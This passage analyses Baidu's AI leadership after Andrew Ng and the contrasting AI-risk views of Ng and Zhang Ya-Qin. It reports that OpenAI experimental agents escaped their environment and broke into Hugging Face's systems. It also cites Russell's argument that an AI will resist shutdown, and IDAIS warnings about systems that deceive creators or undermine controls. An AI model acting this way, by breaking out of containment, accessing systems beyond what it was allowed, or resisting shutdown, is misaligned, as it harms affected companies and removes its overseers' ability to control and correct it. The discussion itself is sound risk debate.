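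These explanations are compatible, and the advertising dispute is plausible so soon after the medical scandal. But the detailed account of the dispute comes from one anonymous person. The official reason also looks incomplete. In August 2018 Lu joined the American start-up investor Y Combinator to lead its research and its new Chinese branch, and after the branch closed in 2019 he kept funding start-ups through MiraclePlus, based in Beijing. These moves fit his stated plan to go into investment better than they fit his difficulty with working in China, although he may have spent less time in China at first.

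After Lu left, Zhang, Wang Haifeng and the head of search, Xiang Hailong, reported directly to Li. Zhang took over Apollo. Jing Kun became head of the DuerOS unit and also reported to Li for the time being.

### The research labs after Ng

Zhang Tong also left Baidu around the time Ng resigned in March 2017, and became head of AI research at Tencent. MIT Technology Review's *Baidu's Plan for Artificial Intelligence without Andrew Ng* (2017) calls him the former leader of the Big Data Lab, while Caixin Global describes him as its deputy director when Tencent hired him. He may have held both posts at different times. Some outsiders took these departures as evidence that Baidu could not keep its best people.

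Sources also disagree about who succeeded Ng. Dou writes that Lin Yuanqing, who had run a department at NEC before he joined Baidu as head of the deep learning institute, took over Ng's position in March 2017. Baidu removed him in a reorganisation at the end of August, and he resigned in October to start an AI company. MIT Technology Review and KrASIA instead name Wang Haifeng as Ng's successor. Perhaps both versions are right, and Lin ran the laboratories from day to day while Wang headed the AI Group above them. Wang is the better answer for the top job, since Baidu later confirmed him in it.

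Wang received his doctorate from the Harbin Institute of Technology and was chief research scientist at Toshiba's research centre before joining Baidu in 2010. He helped found Baidu's departments for language processing, speech and image search, and from 2014 to 2017 he managed the core search products, the company's main business. KrASIA says that he won a fight between factions at Baidu and that Ng left under pressure from that fight, but it gives no evidence for either claim. Baidu promoted Wang to senior vice president and general manager of the AI Group on the day it announced Lu's exit. He became chief technology officer in 2019.

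Under Wang, the AI Group grew from about 1,300 people when Ng left to more than 2,000 scientists and engineers by January 2018, according to ETF Trends. That month Baidu Research opened two laboratories, bringing its total to five, as Peng (2018) reports in *Baidu Research Adds Elite AI Talents, New Labs*. The Business Intelligence Lab was to work on data analysis, and the Robotics and Autonomous Driving Lab on computer vision, including better obstacle detection for Apollo. Baidu expected all five laboratories to work with its AI technology departments to bring research to market faster.

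Baidu Research also hired three established scientists: Kenneth Church, a language specialist from IBM, and two experts in data analysis, Jun Huan from the University of Kansas and Hui Xiong from Rutgers University. In November 2018 it added an advisory board of nine scientists, including the computer vision researcher David Forsyth, according to Zhang Yushuo's *Nine Global AI Scientists Join Baidu Research's Advisory Board* (2018).

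Peng lists the Silicon Valley AI Lab among the three older laboratories, but 成 writes that Baidu merged it into other departments within months of Ng's departure. The merger may have come later than 成 reports, or the laboratory may have lost most of its staff but kept its name.

### Zhang Ya-Qin's presidency

Zhang's work at Baidu was mostly commercial. According to China Daily's *On the move* (2019), he began with new businesses, such as finance and education, and with Baidu's expansion abroad, then moved to cloud computing, chips and quantum computing in his last two years. He was most closely involved with the laboratories in 2017, when he ran the US research arm after Ng resigned.

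In his June 2017 interview with Simonite, Zhang called Ng's departure a loss but said Baidu had "a very deep bench of leaders". He added that more than 60% of its US employees had worked for someone other than Ng. He also said that a new speech recognition system from the US team was already being used in a Baidu product. If he meant Deep Speech, his remark qualifies but does not contradict 成's claim that Deep Speech never replaced the company's existing system on a large scale.

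Zhang saw a commercial advantage in China's rules for self-driving cars. Chinese roads were more complex than American ones, he said, but regulators were more flexible, and mayors were offering to build special areas for testing. He expected the first uses to be in restricted places and said at least two major ports wanted the technology for their trucks. He thought search would remain Baidu's core business for many years, even though many AI services would probably outgrow it.

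In March 2019 Li announced that Zhang, then 53, would retire in October and be the first executive to leave under a new retirement plan. Zhang said he wanted to spend more time with his family, according to KrASIA. Shen links the plan to slower advertising growth and to competition from ByteDance, whose video app Douyin had more than 300 million monthly users, compared with 79 million for Baidu's Haokan. Zhang became known for his warnings about AI only after he left.

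### Li's ethics principles

In late May 2018, about a week after Baidu announced Lu's exit, Li proposed four ethical principles for AI at a conference in Guiyang:

1. The highest principle of AI is that it should be safe and controllable.
2. AI should give people more equal access to technology and its abilities.
3. AI should teach people and help them grow, not surpass or replace them.
4. The ultimate aim of AI is to bring people more freedom and possibilities.

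None of the four principles committed Baidu to a particular action. Li did not define "safe" or "controllable", and the principles included no criteria for judging whether a product complied. Taken literally, the third would have ruled out much of Apollo, since a driverless bus or truck replaces a driver.

The nearest thing to a practical result was Baidu's July 2018 report on the safety of self-driving systems, which recommended practices for manufacturers. The guidance was useful, but Baidu wrote it for its own platform, and there is no publicly known case from these years in which the company stopped a product because of the principles. Li's other statements left the company similar freedom. In March 2018 he said that Chinese consumers were often willing to give up some personal data for convenience, provided their privacy was protected, according to Pandaily's *Baidu CEO*. Xinhua's *Baidu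 CEO wants ethics research in AI strengthened* (2019) reports that he called for government-led research on AI ethics a year later.

In October 2018, Baidu became the first Chinese member of the Partnership on AI, according to TechNode's *Baidu becomes first Chinese firm to join US-based group* (2018). Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft had formed the group in 2016 to study the effects of AI and recommend good practice. In the Partnership's announcement, Zhang said that safety, fairness and transparency "should not be an afterthought". Baidu's AI leaders were to join working groups on subjects such as safety-critical AI and help develop policies and recommendations.

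Baidu had left the Partnership by June 2020. Its director, Terah Lyons, said the company had cited a weaker financial outlook and hoped to return in 2021, according to an extract on Slashdot (2020). The fees cannot have been a serious burden, though. Wired's *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties* (2020) reports that the Partnership had projected revenue of $8.1 million and had 23 company members. Even if those companies paid for everything, the average fee would have been about $350,000, or roughly 0.002% of Baidu's 2019 revenue of $15.4 billion. Wired points to growing tension between the United States and China, which seems a likelier reason, though Baidu did not give it.

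### Competing teams

The rivalry between Baidu's AI teams continued at first after Li returned to direct control in 2018. Wang's AI Group supplied the technology for DuerOS, but an insider told 36Kr that the group was also secretly developing robot products in competition with Jing's unit. Ng's and Jia Lei's speech teams had competed in much the same way a few years earlier.

Baidu later had a similar problem with its AI models. According to 中华网's *李彦宏再谈AI转型的坑 组织效率与资源分散挑战* (2026), Li said at the company's annual conference in November 2026 that Baidu had at first let each department train its own models, which was inefficient and spread resources too thinly. Baidu then gave the work to a single dedicated team.

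## Andrew Ng and Zhang Ya-Qin on the dangers of AI

Ng made his best-known remark about AI risk in February 2015, while he was Baidu's chief scientist. In an interview with the news site Fusion, which survives as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he was asked about warnings from Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking that AI could wipe out humanity. Ng compared efforts to keep AI from becoming evil to "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He said Mars might be crowded and polluted in a few hundred years, but nobody could usefully work on that yet. He repeated the comparison at an Nvidia conference the next month and kept using it until 2017.

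Zhang Ya-Qin was then in charge of new business at Baidu. Since leaving the company, he has argued nearly the opposite, that AI could threaten human survival and that its developers should already be spending heavily to prevent this.

### The claims behind the Mars remark

Ng told Fusion that he saw no "realistic path" from the software he and others were building to software that turned evil. He added that most people he talked to did not think they were on the way to sentience or consciousness. This answers the fear, common in films, of robots that become conscious and turn evil, but the main argument for danger requires neither. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, makes that argument in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019). He argues that designers give a machine a fixed objective but cannot write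 down everything people care about, so a powerful enough machine will damage whatever they left out. It will also resist being switched off, because it cannot achieve its objective if it is off. The argument's weak point is its assumption of a fixed objective, which describes today's language models only loosely.

Ng also thought that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms". He pointed out that translation programs had been trained on almost all the text that existed in both English and Chinese, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and still translated much worse than people. He was right that people learn from much less data, but machines did not have to learn as people do to catch up. Much of the later progress came from one new design, the transformer, together with far more data and computing power. Baidu researchers measured the benefits of more data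 in a scaling study only two years after the interview.

Fusion asked Ng whether he expected sentient AI within 40 years. He did not answer directly, but said that evil AI might be hundreds or even thousands of years away, and that he didn't know. The abilities that worry people now look much closer than that. In China Economic Times's *时报访谈丨张亚勤院士：任何时候都不能只看AI机会而忽视风险* (2026), Zhang describes AI agents that divide a goal into thousands of steps and carry them out, and says that each generation of models now does most of the work of developing the next. In 2026 a group of OpenAI's experimental agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to RT's *Pionero de la IA despeja todas las dudas sobre el 'apocalipsis digital'* (2026). The agents had left the environment their developers made for them, though they were not evil in Ng's sense.

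Ng's claim that early work could not be productive was more reasonable in 2015, when nobody knew what advanced AI would look like, but a counterexample soon appeared. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Dario Amodei, who had worked under Ng at Baidu, published a way to train software on people's judgments of its behaviour. Companies later used this method to make chatbots follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. It does not solve the problem Russell describes, but it was useful work on controlling AI, published while Ng was still making his Mars comparison.

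Ng told Fusion that jobs were the bigger worry. He expected machines to displace workers in all kinds of fields, much faster than industrialisation had displaced farm workers. He may well be right, but a serious problem with jobs is not evidence against a separate problem with controlling AI, and governments can work on both. His prediction also fits awkwardly with his view that AI was still basic. Simple programs could replace workers one trade at a time, but faster and wider displacement would require more capable machines.

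### Russell's replies and Ng's best answer

Russell made two replies to the Mars remark. First, he wrote that if astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to work on it. When work has to start depends on both how far away the threat is and how long a solution takes, so a danger 50 years away is already urgent if the solution takes 60. For AI, neither number is known, so distance alone cannot justify waiting.

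Russell also replied that the analogy is false. Nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments are already putting huge resources into building ever more capable AI. He wrote that a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there.

Ng could answer the asteroid example by saying that astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path and size, so engineers know what they have to deflect. In 2015 AI researchers had no such description of the threat and might have spent years preparing for the wrong kind of machine. The same effort might have achieved more later, on systems that existed. This is a good argument for doing general work first and leaving the details until later, but not for doing nothing, since researchers who wait for a clear description may find that less than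 L years remain.

He could also say that no crew would board a ship to Mars without air, and that AI companies must also make their products safe before customers will trust them. Ng made a similar argument in October 2026 on The Economist's podcast *Inside Tech*, as the Russian state outlet RT reported. He called the break-in at Hugging Face an engineering problem and compared AI with commercial aviation, which became safer as engineers found and fixed faults. This comparison probably fits most AI failures, including the break-in. But engineers could learn from plane crashes because the rest of the world survived them, whereas Russell is concerned with a failure that leaves nobody able to fix the fault.

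### Ng's calculation for the Senate

By December 2023 Ng had replaced Mars with a calculation. In his *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, he estimated the chance that AI would take over and cause human extinction within 100 years. He multiplied the probabilities of three steps:

1. A leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity: less than 1 in 1,000.
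2. Other leading AI systems fail to notice it and raise the alarm or stop it: less than 1 in 100.
3. The system gains the means to kill everyone, for example through nuclear weapons: less than 1 in 100.

The product is 1 in 10 million. Ng noted that if every century carried the same risk, AI would cause extinction about once in a billion years on average. He called the calculation hypothetical and its assumptions debatable, but said he believed the risk was "vanishingly small".

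Multiplying is correct only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened:

P(extinction) = P(A) · P(B | A) · P(C | A and B)

This matters most for the second step. Companies train their leading systems in similar ways and on similar data, so a flaw that turns one system against people may well exist in the others that are supposed to catch it. A system able to evade all of them would also be more likely than average to obtain dangerous weapons. Such changes greatly affect the result. With 1 in 100 for the first step and 1 in 10 for each of the others, the risk is 1 in 10,000, a thousand times Ng's figure. With 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths rises from 800 to 800,000.

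Ng's low figure for the first step relied partly on the idea that advanced AI already knows people want it to obey the law and avoid harm, but an AI could know this without acting on it. Russell cites philosopher Nick Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. The Hugging Face incident weakens Ng's reason for the low figure but does not refute the figure itself, since the agents were not trying to wipe anyone out.

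The statement also shows how much Ng's views had changed since 2015. He no longer thought AI would have to be evil to be dangerous. In his example, someone asks a system to cut carbon emissions and it decides that killing people is the best way. He also now thought some work on the danger was productive. He asked Congress to fund agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology to describe, step by step, how realistic catastrophes could happen and to estimate their odds. He suggested that drug companies becoming able to create many cures quickly and cheaply would be an early warning of AI-made biological weapons. He did not mention job losses in the statement, though they had been his main worry in 2015.

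### Motives and motors

Ng told the senators that large companies had reasons to exaggerate the dangers of AI, because licensing and reporting rules would make it harder for new companies and free, open-source models to compete with them. He added that charities could use such fears to raise money, and speakers could earn fees by talking about them.

These incentives are real, but they are weak evidence about whether the danger is real. Ng also has an incentive to play down the danger, since his firm, AI Fund, builds and backs start-ups that strict rules could hurt. Many of the people who warn about AI, including Russell, are academics with no AI model to protect from competitors.

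His other main argument was that governments should regulate applications rather than the technology itself. An electric motor can power a blender, a car or a weapons laboratory, so he thought it made sense to regulate cars and weapons but not powerful motors. He applied the same reasoning to AI models and criticised rules based on how much computation went into them. He counted a system as technology while a company was still testing it in its data centre, before any customer could use it. The comparison with motors fails here because an AI system, unlike a motor, can break into another company while it is being tested. OpenAI's agents did so, and a rule that covered only finished applications would not have applied to them.

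Ng's language was no softer in September 2026, when he told Bloomberg TV that extinction warnings were "much more science fiction than science" and that the industry was spreading them for publicity and to influence regulation (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*). An Anthropic researcher had just resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, in a post that reached 150 million views. Ng attributed the warnings to a campaign, but Constantin writes that The Next Web's own reporting found people copying each other rather than coordinating.

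The accusation is also hard to apply to Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic. That month he published an essay calling for a slowdown across the leading AI companies, according to PBS News' *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls* (2026). A company trying to shut out small competitors would gain more from licensing rules than from a slowdown that applied to itself, although a slowdown might hurt the leading company less than those trying to catch up.

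### Zhang's warnings

Zhang returned to academia after Baidu. In 2020 he began to set up Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research and became its first dean.

At the China Development Forum in Beijing in March 2024, Zhang proposed that AI developers spend 10% of their funds on studying risk. According to Yicai Global, he said the risk was still manageable but would rise quickly as AI spread from information into physical and biological systems. He described three stages. In the first, AI software produces errors and false information. In the second, AI enters robots, drones and devices connected to the brain. In the third, economic, financial and military systems come to depend on AI.

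The argument is plausible because each stage leaves people less time to correct mistakes. A false statement on a screen does no harm until someone believes it, whereas a drone can hit something before anyone has checked its output. Ng accepts part of this, having told the Senate that a product used by 100 million people deserves stricter rules than one used by 100. But Zhang's stages describe how AI's mistakes become more harmful and do not by themselves explain why people would lose control of it.

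Zhang expanded on that argument in a November 2026 interview with China Economic Times. He said AI could become as dangerous as nuclear weapons or deadly viruses, either because people misused it or because they could not control it. He also saw a paradox in "alignment", the effort to make AI follow human values. An AI able to understand those values might be intelligent enough to develop its own, and even careful alignment could fail as the system kept changing itself. Ng found AI's understanding of human wishes reassuring, while Zhang thinks it may come with the abilities that make AI hard to control. Zhang's paradox describes only a possibility, since a system that understands a value need not reject it.

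Zhang proposed three measures in the interview:

- Developers and regulators should assess the largest models continually and restrict where people use them, while leaving ordinary AI applications mostly alone.
- Companies should label AI-generated content, and every AI agent should belong to an identifiable person or organisation that is responsible for its mistakes.
- Developers of the most advanced models should spend 10% of their research and development money on risk.

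The first of these is the kind of rule Ng compared to regulating powerful motors. Zhang would apply it to models with trillions of parameters, or adjustable weights. Ng has a point, because a smaller model may be just as dangerous. The Hugging Face break-in supports assessing models before release, but not any particular size limit.

### The statements Zhang signed

Two public appeals about AI circulated in the first half of 2023, and Zhang signed one. He refused to sign the other, an open letter proposing a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which drew more than 30,000 signatures. He told China Economic Times that if one company stopped, others would use the chance to speed up. The letter called for all laboratories to stop together, so his objection must have been that some would not comply. Ng also opposed the pause.

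In May 2023 Zhang signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He was one of three Chinese experts among more than 370 early signatories, according to TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023). He said he signed because researchers with no sense of the risk would not take it seriously enough.

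That October he joined Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao in starting the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), where Chinese and Western scientists meet and agree on joint statements. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. The first four rows of the table are based on IDAIS's website, and the last is based on Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

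| Meeting | Main demands or warnings | Zhang Ya-Qin |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Global action on AI safety research and regulation | Co-convened and signed |
| Beijing, March 2024 | A ban on AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power or deceive its creators | Signed |
| Venice, September 2024 | International agreements for AI emergencies | Attended, but not on the list of signatories |
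| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safety checks by developers and red lines that others can verify | Signed |
| London, April 2026 | Joint action against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse | Signed |

The Venice list does include Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, who is a different person.

The signatories' warnings became more immediate over time. In 2024 they wanted to ban AI that deceived its creators. In 2025 they wrote that some existing systems already had the ability and tendency to undermine their developers' controls, so at least one of the red lines from Beijing had been crossed. In London they warned that people with little technical skill would gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states within a year. Ng, by contrast, had expected in 2023 that AI that finds software flaws would favour defenders, who can repair them, unless an attacker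 had much better AI than its victim. The two positions overlap, since the London signatories feared that most of society was unprepared, and a hospital or water company with old software is the kind of weak defender Ng had in mind.

Zhang also co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* with Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Yao and 21 others, published in the journal *Science* in May 2024. They asked large technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use. Another co-author was the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whose work Ng had cited to the Senate to explain why people, even AI scientists, overestimate unlikely disasters.

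The Beijing statement of March 2024 had also called for a third of research budgets. But Zhang proposed 10% at the China Development Forum two weeks later, and was still asking for 10% in November 2026. He does not seem to have explained the difference. He may think 10% is the most that companies would accept, or he may have signed joint statements that went further than his own views.

### Zhang at Baidu and since

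Zhang's public remarks as Baidu's president were much milder. In 2018, when Baidu joined the Partnership on AI, he spoke about safety, fairness and transparency. Seven years after the 2019 World Economic Forum in Davos, he told China Economic Times that he had discussed the duties of large companies there with dozens of other chief executives and presidents, following Facebook's data scandal. He said many of them realised then that more data and stronger AI brought greater responsibility. He is not known to have warned publicly of extinction or a loss of control while at Baidu.

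Zhang has not said that he changed his mind. A book he published in March 2025 collects ten years of his thinking on AI and has a chapter on risk, but it does not show what he believed at the start of that decade. Advances in AI may be enough to explain the change in what he says. More than 20 years ago, his team at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory needed three months to build a digital copy of his face and voice. He now tells this story to point out that the same job takes seconds.

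Zhang still wants people to use AI widely. He calls himself an optimist and argues that people learned to manage fire, electricity and nuclear power. His institute works on AI hospitals, new drugs and self-driving vehicles. His Tsinghua University biography lists him as chairman of the alliance of companies around Apollo and as a director of four public companies. Zhang benefits when AI spreads, so Ng's charge that people exaggerate the danger to shut out competitors fits him poorly. But the measures Zhang recommends would mainly burden the developers of the largest models and would have little effect on the products that he and his institute work on.
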